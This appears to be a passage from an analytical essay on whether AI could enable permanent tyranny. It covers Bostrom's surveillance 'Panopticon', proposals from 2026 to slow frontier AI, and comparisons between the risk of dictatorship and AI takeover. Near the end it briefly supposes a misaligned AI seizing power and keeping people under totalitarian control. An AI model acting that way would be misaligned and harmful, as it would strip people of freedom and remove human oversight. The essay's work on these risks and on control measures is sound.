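| A few firms gain lasting control of AI | Court findings about Google's older businesses; frequent changes of leader among AI models |
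| Their wealth shapes policy | Documented lobbying, as by tobacco companies; how far AI firms get their way is disputed |
| States and firms stop needing most people | No clear effect on overall employment yet; oil states as a partial comparison |
| Surveillance weakens resistance | Surges of unrest about a quarter smaller in Chinese prefectures whose police had more AI |
| Repression becomes total control | Closest case in Xinjiang, with a large human workforce |
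| Total control becomes global and irreversible | None; arguments about mechanisms only |

A long chain can be improbable even if each step looks likely. If each of these six steps had an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 26% chance. At 50% each, the chance would be 1.6%. However, Bales's argument about interaction implies that many sequences are possible, so blocking one might not be enough.

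*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious weakness in a scenario that also includes riots, wars and failing power grids. Advanced chips depend on long international supply chains, and a society in a polycrisis might be unable to keep building data centres, so some of the disruption could stop the process that caused it.

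Kasirzadeh thinks the usual separation of social from existential risks is a mistake, because social harms can build up into an existential catastrophe. But an account that includes nearly every harm from AI gives little guidance on which to tackle first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the response has to come after companies have built the technology, by managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met. Those measures would help against unemployment but would do much less against a ruler who intends to take control.

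### Surveillance as a defence against catastrophe

Some measures against one kind of existential catastrophe could make another more likely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and the threat of punishment would not stop people who were willing to die.

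He hypothesizes that technology will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at both stopping individuals inside their borders and settling the gravest problems between countries. He doesn't claim to know this is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what stopping individuals might involve. Everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1% of world GDP.

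Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might be over. He calls a surveillance system that stands ready but mostly unused "turnkey totalitarianism". Still, he thinks the risk could be worth taking. A carefully designed system, in which several independent bodies must approve each use, might even keep a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis. Waiting for clear evidence might fail because the warning could come only hours or days before an attack, and the system would take years to build.

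Whether this amounts to a recommendation is disputed. Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Bostrom explicitly advocates it if black balls of this kind exist. The paper itself presents the hypothesis as a considerable reason for more surveillance but leaves open whether that reason outweighs the ones against.

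The reply's stronger criticism is that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could defend people against an engineered disease without surveillance. And a government with total surveillance wouldn't have to stop pandemics to stay rich, so it might use its cameras mainly against opponents. This criticism is convincing for diseases, but less so for Bostrom's nuclear example, where no comparable defence exists.

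Another essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom's argument requires only a few. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and could not be deterred, which means at least 8,000 people worldwide. But they would be hard to find for the same reason that rare opponents are. If the AI wrongly flagged 1% of 8 billion people, it would raise 80 million false alarms, or 10,000 for every real plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which is only a hundredth of that number. The officers who review the recordings would clear many of the people wrongly flagged, and spotting somebody assembling a bomb is easier than predicting who will. Even so, the system would need to be extraordinarily accurate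 or employ a huge number of people.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. Humanity could eventually recover from either, which makes it harder to justify building the Panopticon to prevent them, since a government that did so would risk a permanent tyranny. Building it might still be right if the devastation were nearly certain and the tyranny very unlikely.

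### Central control of AI and the 2026 slowdown proposals

The same conflict applies to AI. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and many separate monitors for risks that accumulate. An authority that can stop a company from training a dangerous model can reduce the risk of losing control of AI. It can also decide who gets to have powerful AI, so Caplan's warning about world government is relevant.

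People who agree about every fact can still disagree about central control, because they may differ on how bad a permanent tyranny would be compared with a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Suppose, to use invented figures, that central control lowers the chance of the catastrophe from 5% to 3% and raises the chance of the tyranny from 1% to 2%. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes equally bad should support it, because the combined risk falls from 6% to 5%. Someone who thinks the tyranny twice as bad should be indifferent, since 5 + 2 × 1 and 3 + 2 × 2 both equal 7. If the tyranny is worse than that, central control does more harm than good.

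In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing external evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

The three steps carry very different risks of concentrating power. Outside evaluators add a check on companies, as long as neither the company nor a single politician chooses them. An agreement among leading developers to slow down is more worrying, because competitors who agree on how fast to improve their products can also protect themselves from newcomers. Anthropic is one of those leading developers and might benefit. International limits would need inspectors with real powers, and whoever controlled the inspectors could favour some countries over others.

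Inspectors could enforce a slowdown by monitoring buildings and chips instead of people, because the largest AI models need huge data centres, which are few and hard to hide. Nobody would have to wear anything like Bostrom's neck tags. A slowdown is therefore much less dangerous to liberty than general surveillance, at least for now. But if better methods let people build dangerous systems with much less computing, inspectors would have to look at smaller and smaller facilities, and eventually at ordinary offices and homes.

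Critics of an AI slowdown have mostly given reasons other than the fear of tyranny. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat. The Associated Press reported that President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. The fear of tyranny is a better argument against a slowdown by democracies alone. Forethought estimates a 23% chance of rule by a tiny group, and one of the most likely routes to it is an autocracy overtaking the democracies. A pause that only democracies observed would make that route more likely. The same fear is also a reason for a pause that everyone observed, since it would give legislatures time to restrict what governments may do with AI.

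### Which danger people fear more

In *Into the darkness?*, an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, Bertram (2026) worries that AI will bring "endless tyranny" even if humanity survives. He says he doesn't know how real the threat of extinction is, so he doesn't strictly rank tyranny above it. He argues that people who want to oppose a government have to find each other, debate and plan, and that AI could read all of it as it happens and send the police.

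Bertram thinks even private acts of courage could become impossible. Some people hid the regime's victims in Nazi Germany, but a family hidden in a basement today would change the readings from the house's smart devices. There is a precedent in Xinjiang, where using too much electricity could count against people. But a new baby or a broken boiler would also change the readings, so the police would still have to check many homes. Bertram also argues that moving somewhere remote wouldn't help, because no land is left outside the control of states.

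Bertram is less convincing when he asks why anyone should expect that far-right parties can be removed once they are in power. Kasirzadeh cites Poland as a democracy that used Pegasus spyware against civil society. The party that governed Poland at the time, which said its surveillance was lawful, lost office after the 2023 election. Bertram accepts that some institutions still stand in the way and that leaders grow old and die. He mainly fears what will happen later, when the technology is better, and he offers a plausible mechanism for this but no estimate of its likelihood.

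Others put AI takeover first. Ord gave misaligned AI a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, the highest figure he gave any single risk. According to Kasirzadeh, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that concerns about the ethics of AI were not as "existentially serious" as his own. One reason for this ranking is that extinction leaves nobody to recover, while even a very stable dictatorship might fall. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each year would last 1,000 years on average, a tiny part of the future that extinction would destroy. Someone who cares more about suffering than about lost potential could rank the two the other way, since a life of terror may be worse than no life.

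The two dangers also overlap. An AI that seized power and kept people alive under its control would be running a totalitarian system. A human dictator who relied on AI would need it to obey him reliably, so research on keeping AI under control could remove one of his main obstacles. That is a reason to decide who may give AI systems orders as well as how to make them obey.

A third group rejects both forecasts as speculation. El Louadi dismisses superintelligence on these grounds, and there is a similar reason to doubt permanent tyranny, because the last step in the table lacks evidence. But doubts about the last step don't count against the earlier ones. Someone who expects neither an AI takeover nor a permanent dictatorship can still want strict limits on police databases, because even a regime that lasts only ten years can imprison people.
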